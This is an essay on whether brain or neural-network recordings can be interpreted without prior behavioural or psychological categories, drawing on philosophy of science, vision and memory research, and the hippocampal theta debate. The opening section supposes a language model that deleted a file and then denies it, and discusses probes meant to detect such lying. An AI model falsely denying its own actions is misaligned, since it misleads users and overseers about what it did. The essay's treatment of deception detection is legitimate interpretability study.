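# Whether neural signals can be interpreted without prior behavioural categories

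## The question and the idea that observation depends on theory

Neuroscientists record brain activity, and AI researchers record the numbers a language model computes while it produces text. Some researchers in both fields then describe what the system was doing in psychological terms, such as remembering a place, planning a word or telling a lie. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether recordings alone can support such descriptions, or whether someone must first settle what counts as remembering, planning or lying.

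Suppose engineers have built a lie detector for a language model, a program that turns the model's internal numbers into a score that is high on sentences they labelled as lies. A user asks the model whether it deleted a file. It did, but it outputs a denial, and the score goes up. The denial may be a lie. But the user may have earlier asked the model to play the guilty butler in a detective story, in which case the denial deceives nobody. Or it may be a stock reply that the model produces to any question of that form, whatever it did. The score could be the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, the engineers would look at the earlier conversation and at what the model outputs when the facts are different, and they would also need to decide whether an actor's line is a lie.

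Behavioural categories, such as running or giving a false answer, are classes of conduct that an observer identifies by what a system does and in what circumstances. Psychological categories, such as belief, memory, goal and deception, are classes of states or capacities, which people usually identify through behaviour. A neural signal is any measured activity inside a brain or an artificial neural network. The question is whether anyone can get from neural signals to psychological categories without starting with a category.

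### What researchers record

Neurons send brief electrical pulses, or spikes. An electrode close to a neuron detects them, and the number of spikes per second is the neuron's firing rate. Electrodes that record many neurons at once, in the brain or on the scalp, often show a rhythm, a regular rise and fall in voltage. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity less directly, through the oxygen in the blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) describes the steps. The scanner applies magnetic pulses, and protons in the body give off radio signals, which fade at a different rate where the blood carries more oxygen. Software uses those signals to estimate the oxygen level at each place. Blood just downstream of active neurons carries more oxygen than blood near resting ones, so researchers treat the estimate as a measure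 of neural activity and colour the image accordingly.

An artificial network is easier to record from, because its activity consists of numbers in a computer's memory. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A layer's activation is the list of numbers its units produce for a given input. If the layer has 4,000 units, this list is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. *The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes brains in the same way, with firing rates in place of stored numbers. Inputs that a network has learned to group together produce nearby points.

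A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. In a common design, the probe multiplies each number in an activation *a* by a weight, adds the products and adds a constant, which gives the score *w · a + b*. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the score is high for examples that have the property and low for examples that lack it, so somebody usually has to sort the examples first.

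A contrast pair is two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the same question followed by "yes" and by "no". Researchers subtract one input's activation from the other's and attribute the result to that difference. Averaging the results over many pairs gives a direction in activation space.

A successful probe shows that an activation carries information about a property, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers add a multiple of some direction to the activation, or remove that direction's component, and see how the output changes. Older methods in brain science follow the same logic. In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca studied 22 patients who had lost speech and linked the loss to damage in the left half of the brain. In animals, experimenters can remove or block tissue themselves and repeat the behavioural test.

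### Theory in the instrument and in the eye

For more than a century, philosophers of science have argued that observation depends on what the observer already assumes. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued this from the use of instruments in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, part of a 1906 book. The physiologist Claude Bernard had told experimenters to leave their theories outside the laboratory while they observed the facts. Duhem thought a physiologist could just about do this. Someone who believes that the anterior roots of the spinal nerves carry the fibres for movement can cut one and still record every twitch, including those that the belief rules out. A physicist cannot leave theory outside, because nobody can adjust a physical instrument or interpret its reading without it. Duhem imagined a visitor who watches an experimenter follow a spot of light as an iron bar swings. When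 the visitor asks what he is doing, the experimenter answers that he is measuring the electrical resistance of some spools of wire.

Duhem also concluded that when a prediction fails, at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which. For example, Otto Wiener's experiment on polarised light seemed to refute Franz Neumann's claim about the direction in which such light vibrates. Henri Poincaré replied that one could keep Neumann's claim and change the assumption about what measures the intensity of light. Engineers whose lie detector fails on new sentences have the same difficulty, because the problem may be the probe, the labels or their idea of a lie.

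The American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson moved the argument from instruments to eyesight and supplied the term "theory-laden". In *Patterns of Discovery*, first published in 1958, Hanson (1965) imagines Johannes Kepler, who holds that the sun stands still, and Tycho Brahe, who holds that it circles the earth, watching the dawn from a hill. The same light reaches both men, and both would draw the same bright disc above the same line. Hanson accepted that in one sense they see the same thing, but he denied that they take in identical patches of colour and then interpret them. When a line drawing of a cube flips, so that a viewer sees it from above instead of from below, the viewer is never halfway through an interpretation. For Hanson, seeing a thing includes seeing what would follow if it is that thing, so Tycho sees the sun begin its daily journey, while Kepler sees the horizon turn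 away from the sun.

Another of Hanson's examples is closer to neural signals. Two microbiologists look at the same slide, and one sees an organelle where the other sees a clot left by bad staining. They cannot settle whether the mark belongs to the cell or comes from the method just by looking at the slide.

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, made such differences part of his account of scientific change. His *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), describes a photograph from a bubble chamber, a device that makes the tracks of particles visible. A student sees broken lines in the photograph, while a physicist sees a record of familiar events. Kuhn added that trained scientists have to learn to see again when a scientific tradition breaks down.

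These texts contain three claims, and the evidence for them differs. The boldest claim is that theory changes perception itself. Kuhn supported this with an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people trick playing cards, such as a black four of hearts. People first reported an ordinary card and described the trick card correctly only after repeated exposures.

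A different claim is that theory determines the words used to describe an observation. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier both tested gases by adding nitric oxide over water and noting how far the water rose. Priestley thought the change measured phlogiston, a substance he believed burning things gave off. Lavoisier came to think it measured oxygen. They still agreed about the water levels, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

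Theory also affects what an observer judges relevant. Kuhn supposed that an Aristotelian studying a pendulum would record the stone's weight, its height and the time it took to come to rest, while Galileo recorded the radius, the angle and the time per swing. Neither could later recover from his notes a quantity he had not recorded. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd reported a real case in which a researcher studying orgasm in female stumptail macaques used the male's heart rate as the signal to start recording. Most of the females' orgasms occurred during sex with other females, so the equipment missed most of them.

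The claim that theory shapes perception matters least for brains and networks, because people see activations only as numbers or plots. Disputes in this area are about the words used to describe the data and the choice of what to record.

### Fodor and Churchland on neutral observation

The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1984) argued in *Observation Reconsidered* that the claim about perception was largely false. He used the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal. People who have measured the lines still see them as unequal, which should not happen if everything we believe affects how things look. Fodor granted that perception involves inference, since the eye receives too little information to determine what is out there. But he argued that this inference uses only a small set of built-in assumptions and none of a person's other beliefs.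 If he is right, two scientists with normal eyesight will see much the same thing even when they hold rival theories.

Paul Churchland gave two answers in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality* (1988). The first was that an assumption everybody shares is still an assumption, and may be false. Building it into the species produces agreement, which he called a "universal dogmatism". The second was that training does change perception. People who wear lenses that turn the world upside down adjust in about a week, and are briefly disoriented when they take them off.

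In *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"* (1988), Fodor conceded that perception is biased, but argued that the bias concerns such things as how solid objects project onto a flat retina, and that almost no scientific dispute depends on these. He expected people to adapt to inverting lenses, because a growing animal has to keep recalibrating hand and eye. Fodor saw no case in which learning physics alters how things look, which is what Churchland needed to show.

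Churchland has the stronger case if "neutral" means free of all assumptions. But for neural signals, the useful standard is Fodor's, that an observation should be neutral on the question in dispute. Fodor had already granted that instrument readings presuppose a theory of the instrument. Engineers who record a model's activations must assume that the software copied the right numbers from the right layer, but they can do this without assuming anything about lying. They can therefore agree on the record even if they disagree about whether the model lied or was playing a role.

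### Why dependence on theory need not make a test circular

James Bogen and James Woodward offered another reply in 1988 by separating data from phenomena. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction with Bernard Katz's recordings from nerve fibres. Katz's numbers reflected the nerve, but also the position of the electrodes, the slow decay of the tissue and the footsteps of his teacher A. V. Hill on the stairs. No theory of nerves predicts numbers like these, but theories can predict phenomena, which are regular enough to recur under other conditions. Examples are the typical course of a nerve impulse and the fact that lead melts near 327.5 °C. Researchers infer phenomena from data by identifying sources of error and using statistics.

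In a language model, one score on one sentence is a datum. If a certain direction in the model's activations separated true from false statements across many subjects and wordings, that would be a phenomenon. A researcher can establish it without any psychology, because truth and falsity are properties of statements. Calling the direction "what the model believes" adds a psychological claim.

All of this work relies on some theory, but evidence produced with the help of a theory can still count against it, unless the theory's assumptions guarantee the result. When Robert Millikan measured the charge on oil drops, he assumed that charge comes in equal units, and the assumption shaped both his measurements and his vocabulary. Yet the drops could have yielded no stable unit. In the Michelson-Morley experiment, which looked for the earth's motion through a supposed ether, the experimenters assumed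 that the arms of their apparatus kept their length. Ronald Laymon later showed that the opposite assumption would have led to practically the same prediction. The macaque study is more of a problem because its trigger kept most of the contrary evidence from being recorded.

A good check can also work without settling a theoretical dispute. In the 1920s, the laboratories of Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson disagreed about which elements give off particles under bombardment. Assistants gathered the evidence by counting faint flashes by eye. James Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and, without telling the assistants, alternated normal runs with runs in which no particle could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both.

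One could test a lie detector this way by running it on conversations that contain no lies and counting the alarms. But whoever assembles those conversations has to decide what a lie is, whereas Chadwick could block particles by physically changing the apparatus.

The theory behind a signal need not be psychological. Duhem noted that a physiologist who uses a thermometer or a galvanometer relies on theories from physics. fMRI likewise relies on theories of magnetism and blood chemistry. Neuroscientists who disagreed about whether nerve impulses consist of electric currents could still measure the same voltages.

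Neuroscientists rely on psychology when they state a brain part's function, meaning what it does for the system it belongs to. *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* sets out Barbara Von Eckardt's analysis of how neurologists infer function from brain damage. To say that Broca's area formulates the motor commands for speech, they need to divide speaking into simpler capacities: forming an intention to say something, choosing words for it, formulating the commands, and sending them to the muscles. The damage explains a patient's difficulty only if losing one of those capacities would produce that difficulty. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that neuroscientists use psychological criteria even when they divide the brain into areas.

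### Levels of description

Some of the disagreement about neural signals comes from mixing kinds of description. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for information-processing systems. To illustrate them, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds numbers. At the algorithmic level, it represents them in some notation, say decimal, and adds the digits from the right, carrying when a sum passes nine. At the implementation level, gears or silicon circuits carry out the steps.

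They then ask about deception at each level. What counts as lying for an AI system, and what purpose does it serve in the system's behaviour? How does the model represent what is true, and how does it combine that representation with others to produce a false answer? Which units and layers carry out this process? He and colleagues found that researchers had concentrated on implementation and largely neglected the computational level, where the definition of lying belongs.

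An algorithmic description gives the steps and representations a system uses to produce its output. An intentional description refers to beliefs, desires and intentions, as in "The model is trying to make the user believe that the file is still there". The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of such descriptions in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Someone who takes this stance towards a chess computer assumes that it wants to win and knows the position, and predicts that it will make the move a sensible player would make. This often works for people who know nothing about the program. Dennett held that a system has beliefs if its behaviour can be reliably predicted in this way over a wide range of situations, and that there is nothing more to having beliefs.

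If Dennett is right, no internal signal can establish a belief by itself, because a pattern in behaviour makes it true that someone has the belief. Paul and Patricia Churchland's eliminative materialism holds that the everyday psychology of belief and desire is a false theory, which neuroscience will replace as chemistry replaced phlogiston theory. Paul Churchland argued that brains work by transforming patterns of activity, which look nothing like sentences that someone believes. If he is right, someone who searches recordings for beliefs is looking for the wrong thing, and should expect to find new categories in them. John Bickle instead expects neuroscience to correct everyday psychology but keep its rough account of what many mental states do.

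### Where a category can enter

Researchers can use a behavioural or psychological category at three points in a study. They can use it to choose what to measure, for example by recording from a rat only while it runs. They can use it to name a result, for example by calling a direction "deception" because the sentences that score highest on it look like lies. And they can use it to check that name, for example by counting how often statements that human judges have marked as lies score high.

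The strong claim for recordings is that researchers can reach a justified conclusion such as "this model is lying" with no such category at any of these points. Weaker claims are easier to defend. One is that selection doesn't require categories, because an algorithm can find structure in the activations and people can name it afterwards. Another is that researchers can test a borrowed name without relying on it, for instance by checking whether an intervention changes a particular word as predicted. A still weaker claim is that categories enter throughout but researchers can use recordings to correct them, perhaps by showing that two kinds of false answer everyone had grouped together arise in different ways inside the model.

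Evidence for a weaker claim does not establish the strong one. An algorithm can sort activations into clusters without labels, but someone still has to say what the clusters are, and deception is hard to identify even for people who can read the whole conversation. The philosopher Gary Hatfield has defended nearly the opposite of the strong claim. He argued from research on vision that the psychological description has to come first, and that physiologists depend on it to know what they are looking for.

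## Depth and colour vision: the argument that psychology must come first

Many philosophers have expected brain science to constrain psychology more than the reverse. W. V. O. Quine, for instance, forecast that people would eventually restate psychological claims in physiological or physical terms. Hatfield, Keeley and Hirstein (1998), in *Studies in the Interaction of Psychology and Neuroscience*, objected that philosophers made such forecasts knowing almost nothing about how the two sciences had interacted. Hatfield (2000), in *The Brain's "New" Science*, checked the expectation against research on perception and memory, and found that psychologists had led the way to knowledge of the brain. He also argued that they must do so wherever neuroscientists study mental function. By psychology he meant mainly experimental results, rather than the everyday psychology of belief and desire that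 the Churchlands want to replace.

One can reconstruct the general argument as four premises and a conclusion, though the numbering and wording are not Hatfield's:

1. Neuroscientists who study a mental capacity, such as seeing depth, classify brain structures by what they contribute to that capacity.
2. Every structure has many effects, and its anatomy and electrical activity do not settle which of these effects is its function.
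3. To settle that, researchers need a description of the capacity to which the structure contributes.
4. If the capacity is mental, this description has to come from psychology.
5. Therefore, neuroscientists who study mental capacities need a psychological description before they can classify brain structures by function.

The rods and cones of the retina show how a structure's effects can differ from its function. When light falls on one of these cells, the voltage inside it becomes more negative. Other forms of energy can produce the same response. Sighted people see flashes when an electric current passes near the eye, so a list of everything that changes a rod's voltage would include electricity as well as light. Physiologists still call rods and cones photoreceptors, because they take the eye to be for seeing and not for detecting electric discharges. In the philosopher Larry Wright's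 analysis, a part is for doing something if it is there because it does that thing. Animals have eyes because seeing helped their ancestors, and the flashes are a side effect.

### Depth

Scientists once generally assumed that two eyes help us judge depth because we can sense how far they turn inwards to look at the same object. In 1838, Charles Wheatstone described the stereoscope, a device that shows each eye its own picture. When the two pictures differed as the two eyes' views of a solid object do, people saw a solid object. Comparing the images was enough to produce depth, whatever people sensed about the position of their eyes.

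The difference between the two eyes' images is called binocular disparity. Suppose the eyes are a distance *a* apart and look at a point at distance *D*. A second point, slightly further away by *d*, has a disparity of about *ad/D²* radians. For eyes 6.5 cm apart and a point one metre away, an extra centimetre of depth gives a disparity of roughly 0.04 degrees. One can calculate this from geometry without knowing anything about perception, but Wheatstone's finding that people use disparity to see depth was psychological.

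In the twentieth century, Béla Julesz made pictures with almost no cue to depth except the difference between the two eyes' images. He showed each eye a field of random dots, with the dots in one region shifted slightly sideways in one eye's image. Each image on its own looks like a uniform texture, but when a viewer fuses them, the shifted region stands out in depth. Viewers therefore don't have to recognise a shape in either image before comparing the two. Cumming and DeAngelis (2001) explain that these patterns also drew attention to the correspondence problem. A dot in one image could pair with any of many similar dots in the other, and only the correct pairing gives the correct depth.

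In 1967, the physiologists Horace Barlow, Colin Blakemore and John Pettigrew reported cells in cats that respond to disparity, and David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel soon gave a preliminary report of such cells in monkeys. Hubel, Wiesel and colleagues published the full account of the monkey cells only in 2013, in *Binocular Stereoscopy in Visual Areas V-2, V-3, and V-3A*. They explain that the project had to wait because nobody had yet fully mapped the visual areas in the region where the cells lay.

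In this case, psychology helped researchers choose what to measure. Earlier experiments on people gave physiologists a reason to vary the position of an image in one eye relative to the other. An experimenter who tested each eye separately would have recorded clear responses but missed the cells' selectivity for disparity.

Calling a cell "disparity-selective" describes the stimulus it responds to, and recordings and geometry can justify that label. Calling it "depth-detecting" claims more, and a cell can fit the first label without fitting the second. In 1997, Bruce Cumming and Andrew Parker reversed the contrast in one eye's image, so that black dots corresponded to white ones. Cells in a monkey's primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive most signals from the eyes, still responded to disparity. The monkeys had learned to report whether a surface was near or far, and the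 experimenters needed those reports to discover that the animals could not do so with these patterns.

### Colour

In a colour-matching experiment, a person sees a test light beside a mixture of three lights of fixed colour, say red, green and blue, and adjusts the brightness of the three until the two sides look the same. People with normal colour vision need three lights, and no more, to match any test light, though they must sometimes move one of the three to the test side.

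Thomas Young proposed three kinds of receptor at the start of the nineteenth century, and in the 1850s James Clerk Maxwell and Hermann von Helmholtz developed the idea with colour-mixing experiments. About a century later, physiologists first measured how individual human cones absorb light, and found three types.

A receptor's response to a light is the light's energy at each wavelength multiplied by the receptor's sensitivity there, summed over all wavelengths. Two lights look the same if they produce the same response in every type of receptor, even if their wavelengths are quite different. With three types of receptor, each light can be described by three responses, which define a point in a three-dimensional space. Three suitable fixed lights can be combined to reach any point in that space, if a negative amount means adding that light to the one being matched.

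Matching experiments alone don't reveal the sensitivity of each cone, because replacing the three sensitivity curves with three independent weighted sums of those curves leaves the predicted matches unchanged. The experiments also don't show whether the reduction to three numbers happens in the receptors or somewhere after them. Psychologists could therefore tell physiologists to look for three of something, but physiologists had to find out what the three things were.

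Hatfield also argued that a function in the mathematical sense guided the research, a rule that takes a pair of lights as input and gives "same" or "different" as output. The rule doesn't specify what colour vision is for. The matches would be the same whether colour vision was for finding fruit or for recognising objects in changing light, and a camera with three suitable filters could follow the rule too. So researchers can begin without knowing what a capacity is for, provided they have a precise description of what people can tell apart. That description is close to purely behavioural, since it mentions only lights and judgements of sameness.

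Psychologists also disagreed about colour. Ewald Hering pointed out in the nineteenth century that nobody sees a reddish green, and proposed that the visual system sets red against green and blue against yellow. For decades, this seemed to conflict with the theory that colour vision relies on three types of receptor. Recordings from neurons helped reconcile the two theories by showing that cells further along the visual pathway respond to differences between the signals from different cones.

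### Memory

In 1953, a surgeon removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from a man with severe epilepsy whom researchers called H.M. Afterwards, H.M. could hold a conversation and repeat a short list of digits, but he could not remember new events once his attention had moved on. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror. He improved over three days without remembering that he had done the task before.

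The surgical notes described which tissue was missing, but to say what that tissue had done, Milner needed tests that distinguished remembering digits for a few seconds from recalling an event and from improving at a skill. In 1980, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported that other people with amnesia could also learn and retain a skill, and they described the split as "knowing how" versus "knowing that". The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had drawn the same distinction in 1949.

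H.M.'s case is good evidence that researchers need psychological tests to interpret brain damage, but it does little to show that the categories they start with are correct. After his operation, H.M. had lost one kind of learning and kept another, which made it hard to keep treating memory as a single capacity.

### A sense that people don't have

Electric fish provide a purer test, because researchers had no familiar human experience to guide them. Brian Keeley's contribution to the symposium by Hatfield and colleagues concerns sense organs that respond to electrical signals. Anatomists could describe such an organ but did not know what it did until behavioural research helped explain it. Keeley also credits neurobiology and evolutionary biology.

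The best-known organs of this kind are the ampullae of Lorenzini, jelly-filled tubes in the skin of sharks and rays, which Stefano Lorenzini described in 1678. When physiologists recorded from their nerves in the twentieth century, they first found responses to temperature, then to pressure, and in 1960 to weak voltages. All these responses were real, so the recordings gave several candidates for what the organs detect. Adrianus Kalmijn then hid a flatfish under sand in an agar chamber that let through its electric field but not its smell. Sharks found the fish, but no longer did so when he covered the chamber with a plastic film that blocked the field.

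The category "electric sense" was new. Researchers did not need it at the outset, but they did have to choose finding prey as the behaviour to test. They also needed the recordings, which gave them a reason to try electricity.

### Whether psychology must come first

These cases show that research on behaviour or experience often came before knowledge of the brain, but not that it had to. Hatfield and colleagues themselves distinguish these two claims. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki recommends instead starting with brain activity and then asking which behaviour goes with it. The historical cases alone can't rule out this approach, so Hatfield has to rely on the premises of the argument that psychology must come first.

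The premise about classifying structures by function is true of much of neuroscience, but not all of it. At the start of the twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann divided the human cortex into 47 areas by comparing the types of cell and the thickness of the layers in stained tissue. He could draw these borders without a theory of function, although Bechtel and Mundale (1997) point out in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* that he hoped the map would lead to one.

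Bechtel and Mundale argue that later maps relied more on function. Their example is the 1991 map by Daniel Felleman and David van Essen, which distinguished 32 visual areas in the macaque. Researchers could identify only a minority of these by the look of the tissue. They could identify about half because neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, and the pattern of connections helped them identify almost all. Bechtel and Mundale count both kinds of evidence as functional, since connections carry information and an orderly layout preserves spatial relations. That seems fair, but neither kind requires much psychology. One can trace a nerve fibre, for example, without a theory of seeing. The maps therefore support a weaker conclusion than Hatfield's, namely that anatomy alone did not supply all the borders.

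Hatfield's premise that physical facts leave function open is convincing for the ampullae but less so for the retina. An anatomist who had never heard of vision could notice that a lens casts an image onto the rods and that the rods contain a light-absorbing pigment. With some knowledge of optics and evolutionary biology, they could conclude that rods are for detecting light. It would be much harder to conclude from anatomy that a monkey sees a surface as near.

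Researchers also seem to need some description of the capacity, but it can be minimal. Hubel and Wiesel first tested cells in the visual cortex with light and dark spots, which had worked for cells earlier in the pathway, but they had no success. *Explanatory Pluralism and The Heuristic Identity Theory* (McCauley and Bechtel, 2013) recounts how they then discovered by accident that a bar of light made a cell respond. Charles Gross and colleagues found cells that respond to particular shapes when one of them happened to wave a hand in front of a monkey's screen. No psychological theory had led either group to expect these results.

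Both groups did know they were recording from areas involved in vision. Much of this knowledge came from patients and animals with damaged brains. In the Russo-Japanese War, for example, a new type of bullet left some soldiers blind in only part of their visual field, and Tatsuji Inouye used their wounds to work out which part of the cortex served which part of the field. So the researchers relied on a behavioural category, vision, when they chose where to record and what to show the animal, even though it did not determine what they found.

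Hubel and Wiesel interpreted the cells they studied in terms of the orientation of bars. Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski later used a computer model to suggest that cells with such responses could help work out an object's shape from its shading. A response to a bar is compatible with both descriptions, so it does not settle what the cells do.

The premise that the description must come from psychology is the weakest of the four. A tap below the kneecap stretches a tendon, a sensory neuron responds, and a short chain of cells in the spinal cord makes the thigh muscle contract. Physiologists can explain that reflex, and perhaps say how it helps with posture, without attributing any mental state. Hatfield could correctly reply that his argument covers only mental functions, but that would make the premise nearly true by definition. The shark experiments needed a behavioural category, finding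 prey, but it is unclear whether they also needed a psychological one. A substantial part of the argument still holds, because researchers who want to say that a signal contributes to seeing, remembering or deceiving need some independent way to identify these things.

### Whether the starting categories can change

Researchers can still revise a category they needed to begin with, as Hatfield accepts. *What Can the Mind Tell Us About the Brain?*, a chapter version of his paper, treats psychological phenomena as prior in method but also accepts data about the brain as evidence for psychology.

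Patricia Churchland puts much more weight on revision. She calls her approach "co-evolution", a term she borrowed from biology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She argues that psychologists and neuroscientists should use and correct each other's theories, and that neither should treat their own subject as independent. She warns that a young theory can't improve if it is protected from neighbouring theories. If physicists had declared the early theory of heat independent of mechanics, they would have missed what they later learned about heat from mechanics. In keeping with her eliminativism, she adds that some everyday mental states may turn out to be like the crystal spheres, whose turning Newton's physics doesn't explain because the spheres don't exist.

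Hatfield and colleagues complain that Churchland's 1986 book uses everyday psychology to represent psychology, and so doesn't discuss real interactions between neuroscience and experimental psychology. The complaint has some force against her more sweeping predictions, but not against the idea of co-evolution. Research on vision contains a good example of co-evolution.

In 1982, Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin proposed that visual information follows two main routes after the primary visual cortex, one running down into the temporal lobe and the other up into the parietal lobe. Monkeys with damage to the lower route had trouble telling patterns apart and recognising objects they had seen before, while those with damage to the upper route could not use a visual landmark to choose the right place to respond. Researchers came to call the routes the "what" and "where" pathways, and vision,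 which had seemed to be one capacity, now looked like at least two.

Bechtel and Mundale say that neuroanatomy suggested this division, and that probably nobody would have proposed it from behaviour alone. The second point is plausible, but the first needs qualifying, because by their own account Ungerleider and Mishkin relied largely on studies of how monkeys with brain damage performed on tasks. Anatomy and damage showed where to divide vision, but the words "what" and "where" came from the tasks. The longer journal version, *Multiple realizability revisited* (1999), claims that the organisation of the brain can provide crucial information about the organisation of the mind, and the visual pathways do support that.

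Bechtel and Mundale wanted to go further and cast doubt on multiple realisation, the idea that different kinds of brain state can produce the same mental state. Aizawa (2009) disputes that step in *Neuroscience and multiple realization*. One can accept that evidence about brains has changed how psychologists divide up vision without settling this dispute.

The two-pathway proposal also changed what psychologists measured. Earlier studies had suggested that a single factor explains how quickly a person performs many different mental tasks. Sandra Hale and colleagues then designed tasks that separated identifying an object from locating it, and found people who had an advantage on one kind of task but not the other. The earlier studies had not been designed to detect such a difference.

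David Milner and Melvyn Goodale then revised the division. They studied D.F., a woman whom carbon monoxide poisoning had left unable to recognise objects by their shape. She did badly when asked to turn a card to match the angle of a slot held up in front of her, but when asked to post the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as she reached. Some patients with damage to the parietal lobe have the opposite problem and reach wrongly for things they can describe. Milner and Goodale concluded that the lower pathway serves recognition and the upper one guides action. On this view, "where" was a poor name for the upper pathway, because posting a card requires information about the slot's angle as well as its position.

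This is the clearest case here of brain evidence splitting a psychological category. The studies of D.F. cast doubt on what had been a natural assumption, that someone who can use the angle of a slot to guide a hand can also see the angle. But Milner and Goodale could discover this only by comparing two kinds of behaviour, and their own categories may need revision too. McCauley and Bechtel note that researchers have disputed both the description of the two streams and their independence. In the macaque, about a third of the possible connections between visual areas exist, and many signals pass between the two streams.

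More recent recordings have cast doubt on other labels. Patricia Churchland (2026), in *Introduction to Issue of Principia on Neurophilosophy*, reports that signals related to decisions about movement appear across the cortex, not just in the areas researchers had associated with such decisions. She doubts that familiar labels such as "decision module" fit the brain at all. She also describes how Martin Sereno and colleagues found orderly maps in higher areas of cortex, where researchers had long assumed there were none because these areas were supposed to perform "association".

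Churchland's main example of a new concept comes from the motor cortex. Individual neurons there behave in puzzling ways before and during a reach, so Mark Churchland and Krishna Shenoy looked for patterns across many neurons at once. In a simplified case, a muscle receives the sum of two neurons' firing rates. If one rate rises by five spikes per second and the other falls by five, the muscle's input does not change. Such patterns are "output-null", meaning that the activity changes but the muscles do not immediately respond. Activity during preparation is largely output-null, and it affects the speed of the movement that follows.

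No everyday psychological term corresponds to an output-null pattern, so the example supports Churchland's view that recordings can lead to new concepts. It also shows how much researchers may still need to know about behaviour. Mark Churchland and Shenoy used what the animal was doing to distinguish preparation from execution, and they learned what the preparatory pattern contributes by relating it to the reach.

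## The hippocampal theta rhythm: a clear signal without an agreed meaning

Theta is a rhythm in the electrical activity of the hippocampus. In rodents it rises and falls about 7 to 12 times per second, and it is easy to see in a recording. Yet neuroscientists disagreed for half a century about which behaviour or mental process goes with it. György Buzsáki took part in that dispute, and it helped persuade him that researchers should start with brain activity rather than psychological terms. He explained why in a 2001 essay, which a journal rejected. *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* (Buzsáki, 2020) contains the original text and a new preface.

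### From the orienting response to planning

Buzsáki's teacher, Endre Grastyán, recorded theta in cats and linked it to the orienting response, in which an animal turns its attention to something new. Other researchers proposed that theta was related to attention, perception, working memory or the matching of one stimulus to another. Most of these proposals concern how the brain takes in information. Cornelius Vanderwolf, who studied rats, argued instead that theta accompanies voluntary movement, an output of the brain.

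Buzsáki at first found Vanderwolf's idea ridiculous and tried to refute it. Whenever he and others presented experiments meant to show theta in a motionless animal, which would count against the idea, critics replied that the animal was planning to move. Nobody could say how neurons produce planning, so the argument went no further.

The reply was not unreasonable. Animals presumably do prepare their movements, and, as Duhem pointed out, a failed prediction doesn't show which assumption is wrong. But if theta is the only sign of planning, every case of theta without movement becomes a case of planning, and no recording can count against the claim that theta accompanies voluntary movement. The critics needed a separate sign of planning. They could have asked, for example, whether a motionless rat is more likely to move in the next few seconds if it shows theta than if it doesn't.

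By the time Buzsáki worked in Vanderwolf's laboratory, researchers had linked theta to almost every term in psychology, and he saw that his best chance of fame was to link it to another. New proposals peaked in the 1970s and then dwindled. Buzsáki wrote that no term had gained wide acceptance after 50 years and hundreds of experiments.

He did notice that the proposed terms mostly describe behaviour that prepares for something, while the behaviours without theta include eating, drinking, grooming and copulating. He suggested that a rhythm may put the hippocampus into a state in which its neurons can do work that many behaviours require. If so, it was a mistake to look for one behaviour that theta stands for.

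### Inherited words

Buzsáki blamed the vocabulary. Words such as attention, imagination and will came from philosophy and psychology, mostly before anyone could record from neurons, and he saw little guarantee that each corresponds to a distinct brain mechanism. He also complained that researchers use these words both for what they want to explain and for the explanation, as when they say that we remember because we have memory and that we have memory because we remember. "Planning" was used both ways in the theta dispute, since brain research was supposed to explain it and critics used it to explain the recordings.

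He illustrated the problem with an imaginary study of greed, in which activity changes in three brain areas while people behave greedily. The changes might come from a faster heartbeat or breathing. Even if the experimenters rule this out, a critic can say that the task measured stinginess or selfishness, and the brain activity does not show which word is right.

In a podcast debate recorded in 2020 and reissued as Brain Inspired's *György Buzsáki and David Poeppel (Archive BI 84)* (2026), the neuroscientist Paul Cisek cited Russell Poldrack's observation that about 80 per cent of the psychological terms in use today already existed in 1800, before psychology was a science. It would be surprising if all these terms had survived two centuries of research because they were right, though their age doesn't make them wrong.

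Buzsáki's remedy was to build a new vocabulary from brain patterns and the behaviour that goes with each. His Scientific American article *How the Brain ‘Constructs’ the Outside World* describes an experiment in this spirit. Hippocampal neurons called place cells fire when an animal is in a particular place. Eva Pastalkova and Buzsáki trained rats to alternate between the left and right arms of a maze, and made them run in a wheel for 15 seconds before each trip. If the cells simply represented places, a few of them should have fired continuously while the rat ran on the spot. None of the hundreds of recorded neurons did. Many fired briefly, one after another, and the sequence differed according to which arm the rat would choose next.

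Buzsáki concluded that one could call the same neurons place cells, memory cells or planning cells, depending on the circumstances. The experiment suggests that "place cell" is too narrow a name. But Pastalkova and Buzsáki found this by designing a task that required memory and sorting the trials by the rat's choice, so behaviour was part of the study from the start.

### Measuring how well a description fits

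Buzsáki also complained that when laboratories disagree about whether a neuron's firing correlates with place or attention, they have no independent measure of how much each description leaves unexplained, so they judge a theory by how many laboratories agree with it. He proposed getting such a measure by recording many neurons at once. Each neuron's spikes depend on the activity of its partners, so a large enough sample of partners should predict when it fires. This prediction provides a standard that does not rely on any description of behaviour.

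The procedure has three steps:

1. Predict a neuron's spikes from a behavioural variable, such as the rat's position.
2. Predict the same spikes from the activity of the other recorded neurons.
3. Subtract the score of the behavioural prediction from the score of the neural one. The difference is the error of the behavioural description.

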